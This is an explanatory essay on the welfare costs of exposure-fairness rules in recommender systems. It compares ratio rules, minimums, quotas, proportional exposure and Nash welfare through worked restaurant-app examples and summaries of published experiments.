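Greenwood and colleagues allowed one recommendation per user, but most apps show a list. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested whether users still lose little from fairness when lists are longer. They used film ratings from MovieLens, Amazon product reviews and simulated data, and gave each user 1, 5 or 10 different items. Every item had to receive at least a fraction γ of the highest exposure that could be guaranteed to all items.

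With one item per user, average utility barely changed as γ rose. With ten items and γ = 1, it fell by 15–25%, depending on the data.

One of the flat lines isn't evidence of anything, though, because the constraint has no effect there. The film data has 943 users and 1,680 films, so with one slot per user, some films must get no exposure and the highest possible minimum is zero. With ten slots per user, each film can reach at least five users, and the constraint starts to have an effect. The other two data sets have as many users as items, so they don't have this problem.

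The higher cost depends on whether users agree about the items further down their rankings, as Seputis and colleagues point out. They also attribute it to the extra slots, which an app has to fill with less and less relevant items, but an app without a fairness rule has to do the same.

Suppose an app recommends ten restaurants to ten users, and each restaurant is a different user's favourite, with a utility of 1. One of the restaurants is a pizza place, which has a utility of 0.8 for the other nine users. Every other restaurant has a utility of 0.3 for users whose favourite is elsewhere. If the app shows each user one restaurant, everyone sees their favourite, so exposure is already equal and requiring it doesn't reduce welfare (total utility). If the app shows two, then without a rule nearly everyone sees their favourite and the pizza place, and welfare is 17.5. Equal exposure limits the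 pizza place to two impressions, and welfare falls by 23% to 13.5.

The four-fifths rule hardly reduces the loss in this case. The pizza place can get 2.4 impressions instead of 2, but the loss is still 22%. With many individual businesses, a ratio of 0.8 is close to full equality.

This affects how we read the 15–25%. In the data sets with as many users as items, γ = 1 means exactly equal exposure, which is stricter than a ratio of 0.8, but perhaps not by much. Lower floors reduce users' utility far less. When Seputis and colleagues compared solvers on 500 Amazon users and 500 products, with γ = 0.5 and ten items per user, users' normalised utility was still about 0.95. But a floor at half of an equal share, with no ceiling, permits much more inequality than the four-fifths rule does.

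They also simulated sales and found that moderate constraints, with γ between about 0.3 and 0.6, could increase them. In the simulation, each item sells out after one purchase, so sending everybody to the same few items wastes recommendations. A restaurant can take more than one order, but a busy kitchen has a limit, and an app that ignores it might see a similar benefit from spreading orders. The simulated gains in sales value are less informative because the researchers assumed that unpopular items had a higher value. As they acknowledge, this meant that showing more of those items was bound to look good.

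### One page or the whole platform?

Whether the platform applies the rule to all users together or to each user separately can affect welfare more than the threshold does. In the two-restaurant example, welfare was 87.3 when the ratio had to hold across all users and 71.8 when it had to hold for each user.

*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the difference is as large as possible. There are d + 1 users, d + 1 items and one slot per user. Each user values a different item at 1 and all the others at 1/d. If everyone sees their favourite, every user has a utility of 1 and every item gets one impression. Exposure is already equal, so a platform-wide rule doesn't lower anyone's utility.

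Now require equal exposure inside every list. Each user must see each item with probability 1/(d + 1). Their utility is the chance of seeing their favourite plus the small value of the rest:

1/(d + 1) + d · (1/d) · 1/(d + 1) = 2/(d + 1)

With ten restaurants, utility falls from 1 to 0.2. With 100, it falls to 0.02. Each restaurant still gets one expected impression in total, as it did before, so users have lost most of their utility and no restaurant has gained any exposure. (A restaurant would probably lose orders, because most of its impressions now go to people who don't want it.)

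With ten restaurants, relaxing the threshold to 0.8 within every list would raise users' utility only from 0.20 to 0.22. Making exposure proportional to relevance within each list would help much more, because each user would see their favourite restaurant half the time.

Do and colleagues accept that a rule that applies to every list may make sense in some settings. The obvious example is an employer's one-off search for candidates, not a delivery app.

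### A group of users can get nothing

A platform-wide average can hide how badly a policy serves some users. Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, proved that a policy can satisfy a fairness constraint for items and maximise average utility under that constraint, yet leave a whole group of users with zero utility.

Restaurants can illustrate their numerical example. People search for "dinner", and the app can't tell what each of them wants. Half of them are in a group that always wants pizza. In the other group, 60% want sushi and 40% want curry. Two groups of owners each run three pizza places, three sushi bars and three curry houses. A restaurant of the type a user wants has a relevance of 1 if it belongs to the first owner group and 0.9 if it belongs to the second. Restaurants of other types have a relevance of 0.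 The results page has room for three restaurants.

Across all searches, 50% of people want pizza, 30% want sushi and 20% want curry, so a pizza place is always the best choice on average within each owner group. The constraint determines how the three slots are divided between the two owner groups, but the app fills all three with pizza places under any division. Users who want sushi or curry see nothing they want, even though a page with one restaurant of each type would have had something for everyone.

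The constraint doesn't cause this, because the same users also get nothing when the app maximises average utility without it. Applying the ratio to each individual restaurant would prevent this outcome, since the sushi bars and curry houses would then need exposure too. An app that knew each user's tastes would also avoid it.

Wang and Joachims recommend changing the objective. The app can apply a function that rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, such as a logarithm, to each user group's utility, and add up the results instead of the raw utilities. A gain for a group with very little utility then counts for more than the same gain for a group that already has a lot.

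Average utility fell very little in the test, which compared films with Black and white lead actors. The test used 100 films, genre as the measure of what users want, and invented genre preferences for male and female users. Requiring exposure in proportion to relevance reduced average utility by 0.6%, from 1.518 to 1.509. Adding the objective that protects user groups lowered it to 1.489, a total loss of 1.9%. In this case, protecting a group of users reduced average utility more than protecting a group of films did.

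### Cost in clicks, money or welfare

All of these losses are in whatever metric the platform maximises. A constraint can never raise the maximum of that metric, because the platform could have chosen the same policy without it. But the constraint can raise other metrics.

The rule's effect on revenue depends on what the app maximises. Suppose utilities in the two-restaurant example are chances of an order, each order is worth $10, and A pays the app a 20% commission while B pays 30%. Without the rule, an app that maximises expected orders gets 78 from A and 16 from B, and earns $204. With τ = 0.8, it expects 55.6 and 31.8 orders and earns $206, so orders fall by 7% but revenue rises slightly. An app that maximises commission would already show B to 40 users without the rule and earn $210, so the same rule would reduce its revenue by 1.7%.

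The same applies to welfare when the platform maximises engagement. Suppose the 20 flexible users order from A mostly out of habit, and A is worth 0.6 to them, not the 0.9 the app infers from their orders. B is worth 0.7, as estimated. At τ = 2/3, the app measures a loss of 4, but true welfare rises from 88 to 90. At τ = 0.8, it measures a loss of 6.7, but the true loss is 0.7.

The app can also underestimate the loss. If those users click on B out of curiosity and it is worth only 0.4 to them, the true loss at τ = 0.8 is 12.7, almost twice what the app measures. We therefore can't tell from a fall in engagement whether the rule has reduced welfare at all.

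It is hard to say how much engagement and welfare differ in practice. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the stated interests of 698 users of a news recommender with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was on their list of interests. But the set of categories they mostly read overlapped with that list by only 0.23 on average, on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical. Clicks partly reflect stated interests, but either one could be the better guide to users' welfare.

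Viewing time is probably a worse measure than orders. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who deliberately decide whether to engage with a recommendation but don't consciously control how long they stay. In that model, a longer visit doesn't mean the user got more out of it. An exposure rule could even increase viewing time by making people scroll further to find a restaurant they like, and a platform that tracked only viewing time would count this as a benefit.

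Lost engagement can still harm users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. Matching people to what they like benefits them, and an exposure rule gives up some of that benefit. But a bestseller list concentrates exposure on the same few items for everyone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much users would lose under a rule that spreads exposure. To measure that, a platform would have to apply the rule to some of its users and ask them later whether they were glad they ordered.

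## Can protected exposure raise welfare by keeping businesses on the platform?

The previous section's account of the losses assumes that the same businesses stay on the app whatever it shows. But a restaurant with too few customers may close, and then the users who liked it best lose it. An exposure rule that prevents this could leave users better off in the long run, even though it shows some of them a second choice now.

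In the two-restaurant example, suppose B closes if it gets fewer than 30 impressions in a month. If the app shows everyone their favourite, B gets 20 and closes after the first month. All 100 users then see A. Nothing changes for the 80 who preferred A, but the 20 who preferred B drop from a utility of 0.8 to 0.3.

| Policy | Impressions of A | Impressions of B | Welfare in the first month | Welfare in later months |
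|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their favourite | 80 | 20 | 94 | 84 |
| B gets at least 30 impressions | 70 | 30 | 92 | 92 |
| Four-fifths rule | 55.6 | 44.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 |

With a floor of 30, the app shows B to ten of the flexible users, who lose 0.2 each. This lowers welfare by 2 in the first month and raises it by 8 in every later month. The four-fifths rule lowers welfare by 6.7 in the first month and then raises it by 3.3 a month, so it takes three months to break even. Both are better than losing B, but the four-fifths rule moves more than twice as many impressions as B needs to stay.

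These results depend on how many impressions each restaurant needs:

- If B can survive on 20, the four-fifths rule lowers welfare and saves nothing.
- If B needs 45, it closes even under the four-fifths rule, which gives it only 44.4. A floor of 45 would keep it open, with a welfare of 87.
- If B needs more than 50, keeping it open costs users more than losing it.
- If A needs 60, perhaps because it has a bigger kitchen to pay for, the four-fifths rule closes A. Everyone then sees B, and welfare falls to 54.

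### Recommending with survival thresholds

Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, studied how a platform should choose what to recommend when every provider has a threshold like this. In their model, a provider leaves for good at the end of a period if its total engagement, such as views, was below its threshold.

One of their examples has six users and three providers along a line, and each provider needs two users per period to stay. A user's utility is 2 minus the distance to the provider they are shown. Three users are closest to the first provider, two to the second and one to the third. If two users are almost halfway between providers, showing everyone their closest provider gives a total utility of 10.2 at first. The third provider then leaves, its only user's utility drops from 2 to 0, and the total stays at 8.2 from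 then on.

The best policy moves one user from the second provider to the third. That leaves the second provider short, so the policy also moves one user from the first provider to the second. Both users were nearly halfway between providers, so they lose only 0.2 each, and the total is 9.8 in every period.

The four-fifths rule would not keep every provider on the platform here. Suppose each user stands for 1,000 people, so each provider needs 2,000 to stay. The policy that satisfies the ratio with the smallest loss gives the first provider 2,308 people and the other two 1,846 each. Those two fall short and leave, although the exposure ratio meets the 0.8 threshold.

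To find the best policy, Mladenov and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable for each provider to the matching problem. In the notation used for the linear program, with s(b) as the survival threshold of business b, the limits are

E(b) ≥ s(b) · y(b) and p(u,b) ≤ y(b), where y(b) is 0 or 1

If y(b) is 1, the business must get at least s(b), which is enough for it to survive. If y(b) is 0, the app can't show it to anyone.

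The yes-or-no variables make this an integer program, similar to deciding which warehouses to open when each needs a minimum number of customers. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. But once the platform has chosen which providers to keep, the rest is an ordinary linear program, so the platform can start with no providers and repeatedly add the one that raises welfare most. Mladenov and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time method of this kind reaches at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible welfare. In their experiments, they used a faster method that allows fractional values of y(b), solves the linear program and then rounds. In preliminary tests, this faster method did as well as adding providers one by one.

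This program can let a provider leave the platform when keeping it would lower users' welfare. A ratio rule can't, because it covers every business on the platform. Mladenov and colleagues similarly criticize exposure constraints like those of Singh and Joachims for putting commitments to providers ahead of users' welfare.

### How much did users gain in simulation?

The researchers tested their policy on simulated users, with the same survival threshold for all providers. In the first test, 50 providers competed for about 4,500 users, and each needed 80 to survive. When some topics were much more popular than others, showing everyone their closest match left an average of 34 providers, compared with 42 under the new policy. Average utility rose from −5.7 to −3.4, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. When topics were equally popular, the new policy raised the average number of surviving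 providers from 44 to 48 and average utility from −2.4 to −1.2.

The difference was larger when about 900 users each saw four providers at a time. Showing the closest matches kept only 12 of the 50 providers on the platform, while the new policy kept 34 and raised welfare by 31%. The largest loss for any user, measured against a policy designed just for that user, rose slightly from 36.6 to 37.9. In a version where each further recommendation was worth a tenth of the one before, the new policy kept 47 providers, raised welfare by 34%, and cut the largest individual loss from 10.2 to 7.2. Users who gain less from their second, third and fourth recommendations lose little when those recommendations support struggling providers.

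Mladenov and colleagues also found gains for users and providers in simulations built from film ratings and Twitter follows. The Twitter simulation shows that a minimum threshold and a ratio can have very different effects. Each of its 300 accounts needed 10 users to stay on the platform, and there were only 566 users, so at most 56 accounts could stay. A four-fifths rule across all 300 would give no account more than 2.4 users, so all of them would leave.

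Spreading exposure at random doesn't solve this either. The researchers tried a policy that drew providers by lottery, with better odds for closer matches. It did worse than always showing the closest match, because it took users from some providers without sending enough to any one provider that needed them.

All of this assumes that the platform knows users' tastes and providers' thresholds. A real app might know how many orders a restaurant gets but not its rent or walk-in revenue. The model also has no new providers to replace those that leave, so each departure does more harm than it would in a city where another restaurant soon takes over the lease.

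### What happened on real platforms?

The argument for protecting exposure assumes that a platform can move exposure to neglected providers without driving users away, and that those providers will then stay or become more active. A platform can test both assumptions.

VolunteerMatch, a US website for finding volunteer work, tested the first part. Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) describes the original site as a kind of job board that ranked opportunities by distance and posting date. Everyone in the same zip code saw the same list, so a few opportunities got far more volunteers than they needed while others got none.

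Manshadi and colleagues, in *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm*, replaced this with SmartSort, which lowers an opportunity's score each time someone signs up. An opportunity with the top score of 10 falls to about 9.5 after one sign-up. In one central Dallas zip code, the last opportunity on the first page had an average score of 9.8, so an opportunity at 9.5 would drop off the page and another nearby would replace it. In a zip code on the outskirts, that average was 9.3, so it would stay. The penalty therefore changes the first page most where volunteers have good alternatives.

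The researchers ran SmartSort in Dallas–Fort Worth for ten weeks in the summer of 2022, using Houston for comparison, and ran a second experiment in Southern California. In both, the number of opportunities with at least one sign-up each week rose by about 8%, and the total number of sign-ups didn't fall significantly. If the effect were the same nationwide, 30,000 sign-ups a year would go to opportunities that would otherwise have had none.

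The Dallas result is less certain than it sounds. Manshadi and colleagues estimated an effect of about 8% with a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect. Adjusting for total weekly sign-ups reduced the standard error to under 3 points. They had good reason to adjust, because total sign-ups explain much of the week-to-week variation and were almost unrelated to the new ranking. The raw counts also fit the explanation. Opportunities with exactly one sign-up increased by 21% in Dallas and 7% in Houston, while those with three or more fell by 3% in Dallas and rose by 34% in Houston.

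VolunteerMatch made SmartSort its default and has since merged with Idealist, another volunteering site. But a volunteer opportunity may need only one person, so it loses little if its fiftieth sign-up goes elsewhere, whereas a restaurant would lose a sale. The researchers also counted sign-ups and did not measure whether organisations stayed on the site.

A test on the short-video app Kwai came closer to measuring whether providers stay. In *Creator-Side Recommender System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reserved 2% of all exposure for a system that finds 200 suitable viewers for each new video. It favours viewers who are likely to like or comment, because creators can see likes and comments but not how long people watched. Users in the test and control groups saw only videos by creators in their own group, so none of the new exposure went to creators in the control group.

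After 21 days, the number of creators posting on a given day was 2.9% higher with the new system. The first version alone had increased the number of new videos reaching 1,000 views by 11.7%. Since the system picked only 200 viewers per video, most of those views came from Kwai's ordinary recommender, which had apparently learned from the early reactions. The comparison was also demanding, because Kwai already boosted new videos with few views.

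Chen, Liu and colleagues say that neither daily users nor viewing time fell, but they give no figures. So the test supports the claim that exposure keeps creators active, with little apparent harm to users, but it doesn't show that users gained from the extra videos. A 2% reserve is also tiny compared with the large share of impressions that a four-fifths rule could require an app to redirect.

### Are neglected sellers any good?

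Users gain from keeping a business only if they would have liked it. Jin and Sun (2025) studied this in *Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms* with 2019 data from a large Chinese shopping site. Of every 10,000 sellers who registered and verified their identity that year, about half had a visitor within a year, and 1,525 made a sale. Only 62 were among the top 10% of sellers by revenue a month after registering.

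Jin and Sun then compared the products that shoppers clicked on during the same search. Shoppers were 1.3 percentage points more likely to buy a product from a new seller than one from an established seller, which they bought 17% of the time on average. Adjusting for differences such as price and ratings reduced the gap to 0.3 points. Shoppers who bought from new sellers also returned fewer products and came back more often. Across similar searches, each additional new seller among the clicked products was associated with a 0.2 to 0.3 point higher chance that the shopper bought something.

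The researchers conclude that the site showed new sellers too rarely. That is plausible, but the comparison included only sellers who had already attracted a click, and those nobody clicked on may have been much worse. The study can therefore support showing promising newcomers somewhat more often, but not giving all newcomers nearly equal exposure.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers offered free online training to over two million new sellers, who then advertised slightly more and got 1.3% more traffic. Shoppers still preferred these sellers to established ones, but returned their products a little more often than those of untrained newcomers. The quality of new sellers may therefore decline as the site shows more of them, although most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

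Jin and Sun cite two experiments in which new suppliers grew faster and were more likely to survive after researchers gave them business. One, reported in *Search and Information Frictions on Global E-Commerce Platforms* (Bai and colleagues, 2020), was a randomised experiment on the export site AliExpress. It found that early sales could make a new exporter more visible, but that the huge number of exporters undermined this effect. According to their model, the market would work better with fewer inactive sellers. If a site divides its customers among too many newcomers, the good ones may not sell enough to stand out.

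The Chinese shopping site may have had this problem. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of new sellers with any visitors rose from 32% to 51%, but the share with at least 100 visitors a month fell from 28% to 23%, and the share that made a sale fell from 19% to 15%.

### Effort when ratings are biased

So far, the quality of each business has been fixed. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, let it change. Their model has 40 providers of a service such as home rental, half of them from a marginalised group. Providers choose between high and low effort, and tend to copy whichever earns more in their own group. After each job, the customer rates the provider Good for high effort and Bad for low effort, but some customers rate marginalised providers Bad even for high effort.

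The platform shows each customer a list of providers and decides how many places to reserve for those rated Good. It can also reserve some of those places for marginalised providers. Smit and Santos measure user experience as the chance that a customer gets a high-effort provider. Their parity ratio is the worse-off group's average earnings divided by the better-off group's, so it measures income rather than exposure.

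If neither the platform nor the customers use ratings, providers make no effort. In an example with lists of ten and a 30% chance of an unfair Bad rating, reserving five places for Good providers motivated the dominant group but not the marginalised one, while reserving all ten motivated both.

A platform that ignores group membership then faces a trade-off. Reserving more places for Good providers improves the experience for users, but beyond a certain point it reduces parity, because unfair ratings keep marginalised providers out of those places.

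Reserving places for marginalised providers with Good ratings mostly removed this trade-off. Parity rose a lot, and user experience hardly changed because the providers who gained places were also working hard. With lists of 20 and customers who paid close attention to ratings, the best number of reserved places was three when 15% of ratings were unfair and nine when half were. The platform doesn't need to know the exact bias. Choosing the number of places for the worst case gave better parity than reserving none, even when the range of possible biases was very wide.

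Reserving too many places worsened user experience when ratings were only slightly biased and marginalised providers took almost all the reserved places. In that case, the dominant group had little reason to work hard, because the platform showed them about as often whether they did or not.

These results come from a simulation in which nobody joins or leaves, so they don't show whether such a policy keeps businesses open. The policy also reserves places only for providers with a Good rating, a condition that a four-fifths rule on exposure does not have.

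### Does guaranteed exposure reward poor businesses?

A restaurant that will get its impressions regardless of quality has less reason to cook well. The size of this effect depends on whether the rule compares the exposure of groups or of single businesses.

In Smit and Santos's model, a job brings in 1.2 and high effort costs 1. A hard-working provider keeps 0.2 per job and a lazy one keeps 1.2, so high effort is more profitable only if it brings more than six times as many customers. A four-fifths rule applied to individual providers would limit the best to 1.25 times the exposure of the worst. Customers would still choose by rating. If they give a Bad provider a fifth of the weight of a Good one, they would pick a provider listed with 19 Good ones 4.8 times as often if it were rated Good rather than Bad. Together, these effects would bring a hard-working provider at most 1.25 × 4.8 = 6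 times as many customers, so high effort would only break even with low effort. It would be less profitable than low effort for providers whose good work sometimes earns a bad rating.

Smit and Santos deliberately chose thin margins. If high effort cost 0.5 instead of 1, it would need to bring in only 1.7 times as many customers to be worthwhile, and customers' own choices would be enough to encourage it. Restaurants also have reasons to cook well apart from the app's ranking, such as keeping regulars and attracting walk-in customers.

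A rule for groups preserves more of the incentive to improve, because restaurants in the same group still compete for the group's exposure. Dividing exposure by predicted relevance also preserves more of it. A restaurant with twice the predicted relevance of another must then get between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much exposure, so restaurants benefit from improving if the predictions reflect the improvement.

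Protecting a business can also keep out a better one. Suppose B's closure would make room for a new restaurant, C, which is worth 0.1 more than B to every user and also needs 30 impressions. With a floor of 30, welfare is 92 with B and 95 with C, so keeping B open lowers users' welfare by 3 a month. Neither Mladenov and colleagues nor Smit and Santos include new arrivals, so their results leave out this loss.

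But a good business can have a poor record. Stanford describes a similar problem at Feeding America, a US network of food banks, whose system offered surplus food more often to agencies that were likely to accept it. Small agencies often wanted the food but missed offers because nobody was free to check for them or collect it. In simulations, a new system that made offers to several agencies at once reduced food waste and made the agencies' shares more equal.

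None of these field studies measured whether businesses made less effort once they had guaranteed exposure. Kwai's design limits this risk because each new video gets a small trial audience and then has to compete. A four-fifths rule that counts exposure per business does not limit it, because a restaurant would keep its share no matter how many users had tried it and disliked it.

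## Why a ratio and not a minimum, a quota or a welfare function?

A ratio rule is one way to protect businesses that get little exposure. A platform could instead guarantee every business a minimum, reserve a share for each group, make exposure proportional to relevance, or maximise a welfare function that gives extra weight to the worst-off. These rules differ most in how they treat a business that hardly anyone wants.

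Suppose 100 users with one slot each can order from three restaurants:

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 38 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

C has two fans, and everyone else would rather eat elsewhere. A belongs to a chain, while B and C are independent. The best policy under each rule is:

| Rule | Impressions of A | Impressions of B | Impressions of C | Welfare | Linear program? |
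|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 38 | 2 | 96.2 | Yes |
| Exposure ratio of 0.8 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 28.6 | 72.5 | Yes |
| Minimum of 16 | 60 | 24 | 16 | 85.0 | Yes |
| Minimum of 26 | 48 | 26 | 26 | 75.8 | Yes |
| Half for independents | 50 | 48 | 2 | 92.2 | Yes |
| Proportional to relevance | 49.1 | 43.6 | 7.3 | 89.2 | Yes |
| Welfare plus a bonus for low exposure | 55.2 | 35.6 | 9.2 | 89.9 | No |
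| Nash welfare | 40 | 38 | 22 | 78.2 | No |

The ratio rule lowers welfare most, by 25%. C must get at least 0.8 times as many impressions as the leader, which is 28.6 impressions even if A and B tie for the lead. The app therefore has to show C to nearly 27 people who value it at 0.1.

### A guaranteed minimum

Patro and colleagues proposed a minimum in *FairRec* and compared it to a minimum wage, which raises the lowest incomes without making all incomes equal. With m users, k slots per user and n businesses, the limit is

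E(b) ≥ ⌊α · m · k / n⌋ for every business b

The brackets mean rounding down, and the platform picks α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the minimum is the maximin share, the most a platform can guarantee every business at once. In the example, that is 33 impressions. The two minimums in the table use α = 0.5 and α = 0.8.

This limit is linear, but FairRec also protects users from bearing unequal losses. Its condition is envy-freeness up to one item: no user would prefer another user's list to their own after removing the best item from the other list. That adds a limit for every pair of users, or about 125 million for the 11,172 New York users in the Google data. Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, an extended version of the paper, note that standard integer programming doesn't scale well to this many limits. FairRec uses a faster procedure:

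1. Make as many copies of each business as the minimum requires.
2. Let users take turns. Each gets the available business with the highest score that isn't already on their list. Stop when the copies run out or someone has nothing left to pick.
3. Fill the remaining places with each user's top-scored businesses, ignoring the number of copies.

Taking turns limits envy because a user who picks late still makes their first pick before anyone makes a second. They can envy an earlier user only for that user's first pick.

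The procedure can stop before every business reaches the minimum. Biswas and colleagues proved that every business appears at least once, and that at least a fraction 1 − ℓ/(m + 1) of businesses reach a minimum of ℓ impressions. For the 855 New York businesses with 20 slots per user, the maximin share is 261 impressions, and at least 97.7% of businesses are guaranteed it. The guarantee is much weaker when there are many businesses. In data from the music site Last.fm, which has 17,632 artists and 1,892 users, the maximin share is two impressions.

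In the experiments, nearly all businesses reached their minimum, and users lost little. With α = 0.5 and places scored by rating divided by distance, users kept 98.3% of their best possible utility. Even with α = 1, businesses lost at most 20% of their previous exposure on average, though the popular ones lost more.

A platform can also set a lower minimum for a restaurant like C. Biswas and colleagues tested a version that set α to 0.2 times the business's star rating, after rounding the rating down to a whole number. This guaranteed a five-star place the full maximin share and a place with 3.2 stars 60% of it. Every business reached its own minimum, and users again lost very little.

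A minimum doesn't limit how much exposure the top business gets. With 100 businesses and α = 0.8, 99 of them could have 0.8% of the impressions each while the last has 20.8%, which is 26 times as much. Biswas and colleagues allow this deliberately because they worry that requiring uniform exposure would discourage businesses from improving.

### A fixed share for each group

A quota sets the share s(g) of all exposure that group g receives:

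Σ E(b), summed over the businesses in g = s(g) · total exposure

A quota is also a linear constraint. In the example, reserving half of the impressions for independent restaurants makes recommendations only slightly worse for users, because the app can move ten of A's users to B, their second choice. But C, which is also independent, gains no impressions.

In *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation*, Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2022) built a method for meeting such targets. It reorders one user's list at a time rather than solving a linear program, and it balances the total predicted relevance against the distance between the target shares and the actual ones. They tried four targets: a group's share of the catalogue, its share of past interactions, its share of the user's own history, and an equal share for every group.

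In the film data, women directed 10% of the films, and their films got 6% of the exposure. Aiming for women's share of the catalogue raised their share of exposure to 9%, and aiming for an equal share raised it to 47%. A standard accuracy score fell from 0.13 to 0.12 with the catalogue target and to 0.11 with the equal-share target. On a site for online courses, the equal-share target raised the share of exposure for courses taught by women from 8% to 53%, and accuracy fell from 0.05 to 0.04.

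Whether a four-fifths rule on exposure per film is satisfied depends on the target. If the target gives films by women 47% of exposure, the average film by a woman gets about eight times the exposure of the average film by a man, so the rule fails because films by men get too little. If the target is 9%, the ratio is 0.89 and the rule is satisfied.

The equal-share target also reduced the proportion of films that appeared on at least one user's list from 53% to 49%. Marras and colleagues think their method replaced rarely shown films by men with films by women that other users were already seeing. If so, a group can reach its quota while some of its members are still not recommended to anyone.

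### Exposure in proportion to relevance

The third alternative makes E(b)/V(b), a business's exposure divided by its total relevance, equal for every business, and the program stays linear. C has 7.3% of the relevance summed over all businesses, so it gets 7.3 impressions, which seems sensible for a restaurant with two fans.

Biswas and colleagues object that proportional exposure could reproduce the inequality it was meant to reduce if the relevance scores favour businesses that are already popular.

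Do and colleagues proved that, even with perfect scores, proportional exposure can both lower users' utility and make exposure more unequal. For example, suppose ten restaurants are each the favourite of ten different users, who value it at 1. One is a pizza place that the other 90 users value at 0.5, and all remaining utilities are zero. If everyone sees their favourite, welfare is 100 and every restaurant gets ten impressions.

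The pizza place has a total relevance of 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55, and each of the others has 10. Proportional exposure therefore gives the pizza place 37.9 impressions and the others 6.9 each. Welfare falls to 86, and the exposure ratio falls from 1 to 0.18. As the number of restaurants grows, the loss of welfare approaches one sixth. The pizza place gets its extra exposure from the many people for whom it is only the second choice. A four-fifths rule per business would change nothing here, because exposure is already equal.

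### Giving extra weight to the worst-off

Instead of adding a limit, Do and colleagues change what the platform maximises:

(1 − λ) · Σ ψ(utility of each user, α₁) + λ · Σ ψ(exposure of each business, α₂)

The function ψ(x, α) is x^α if α is positive, log x if α is zero, and −x^α if α is negative. If α is below 1, each further unit is worth less than the one before. With a logarithm, one more impression is worth about 25 times as much to a business with 2 impressions as to one with 60. The weight λ controls how much businesses count compared with users. (This α has nothing to do with the one in FairRec.)

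The table's "bonus for low exposure" adds 10 times the logarithm of each restaurant's exposure to ordinary welfare. C gets 9.2 impressions because showing it to users more often would reduce ordinary welfare by more than it would increase the total bonus.

Do and colleagues judge policies by generalised Lorenz curves. One curve plots the running total of users' utility, from the worst-off user to the best-off, and a second does the same for businesses' exposure. A policy is Lorenz-efficient if no other policy can raise any of these running totals without lowering another. Do and colleagues proved that maximising their welfare function always gives a Lorenz-efficient policy if α₁ and α₂ are both below 1 and λ is strictly between 0 and 1.

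The welfare function is curved, so maximizing it isn't a linear program, but the solution method, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, resembles the one with bonuses and deductions. In each round, the app works out how much one more unit of utility for each user, or of exposure for each business, would add to the function. It uses these values to adjust the scores, sorts each user's list, and blends the result with the lists from earlier rounds. Each round needs only one sort per user.

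In a test on Last.fm data, Do and colleagues compared their method with FairRec, equal exposure and proportional exposure. When the Gini index of exposure was 0.5 or lower, their method gave users more total utility than the other three at the same level of inequality. But when they measured inequality by the standard deviation, equal exposure did best, because it directly minimises that measure.

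Giving extra weight to the worst-off can greatly reduce total utility. In another test, which matched Twitter users who might follow each other, a strong weight raised the combined utility of the worst-off 10% from 120 to 280 but lowered everyone's total from about 17,000 to 6,400.

**Nash welfare** is a related objective that multiplies the outcomes of all businesses. Uehara, Ikeda and colleagues (2024), in *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm*, credit its use in ranking to Saito and Joachims, who proposed it in 2022. The platform maximises

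Σ log Imp(b), summed over all businesses

where Imp(b) is the exposure of b weighted by its relevance to the users who see it, roughly its expected clicks or orders. Maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product.

In the example, the outcomes without a rule are 60 for A, 34.2 for B and 2 for C, with a product of 4,104. Under Nash welfare, 20 of A's users move to C. A's outcome falls by a third to 40 and C's doubles to 4, so the product rises to 5,472. Those 20 users lose 0.9 each so that C can gain 2.

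C gets so much because Nash welfare multiplies utilities, which makes only relative changes matter. If everyone valued C half as much, the best policy would be the same. This protects businesses whose scores are too low for every user, but also businesses whose low scores are accurate.

Commercial software solves the problem slowly. Uehara and colleagues developed a method that was about 1,000 times as fast on a graphics processor and produced rankings of similar quality. They tested it with about 1,000 users and at most 500 items, so it is unclear how well it would work for a large delivery app.

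### One small business can hold everyone down

Under a ratio rule, no business can have more than 1.25 times the exposure of the least-exposed one. If one of 1,000 restaurants can get only 50 impressions a month, none of the others may get more than 62.5, and the app may not have enough restaurants to fill its screens. That restaurant couldn't meet a minimum above 50, but a minimum wouldn't cap the others.

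A ratio gives a platform a reason to remove unpopular businesses. If the app in the example drops C, a ratio of 0.8 between A and B lowers welfare only slightly, to 92.8. C's two fans lose 1.6 in total, but overall welfare is 20 higher than when the app had to show C to everyone else. A minimum of 16 gives the platform the same reason to drop C, but the gain is only about half as large. A rule meant to protect small restaurants could therefore lead to stricter conditions for joining the app.

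The platform can reduce this problem by comparing large groups, by exempting businesses that can't reach enough users, or by dividing exposure by relevance. Each of these gives a restaurant like C less protection.

### Levelling down

A platform can raise a ratio by helping the business at the bottom or by hurting the one at the top. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for equality that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

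If the businesses share a fixed number of slots, this can't happen, since every impression that one loses goes to another. But many apps can fill a slot with an ad or one of their own products, or leave it blank. Suppose the platform in the example values a slot filled with its own content at 0.75. Without a rule, it never shows its own content, because A, B and C are each worth at least 0.9 to the users who see them. With a ratio of 0.8, its best policy is to show C to its two fans, cut A and B to 2.5 impressions each, and fill the other 93 slots itself. This brings the exposure ratio to exactly 0.8 without giving C any more impressions.

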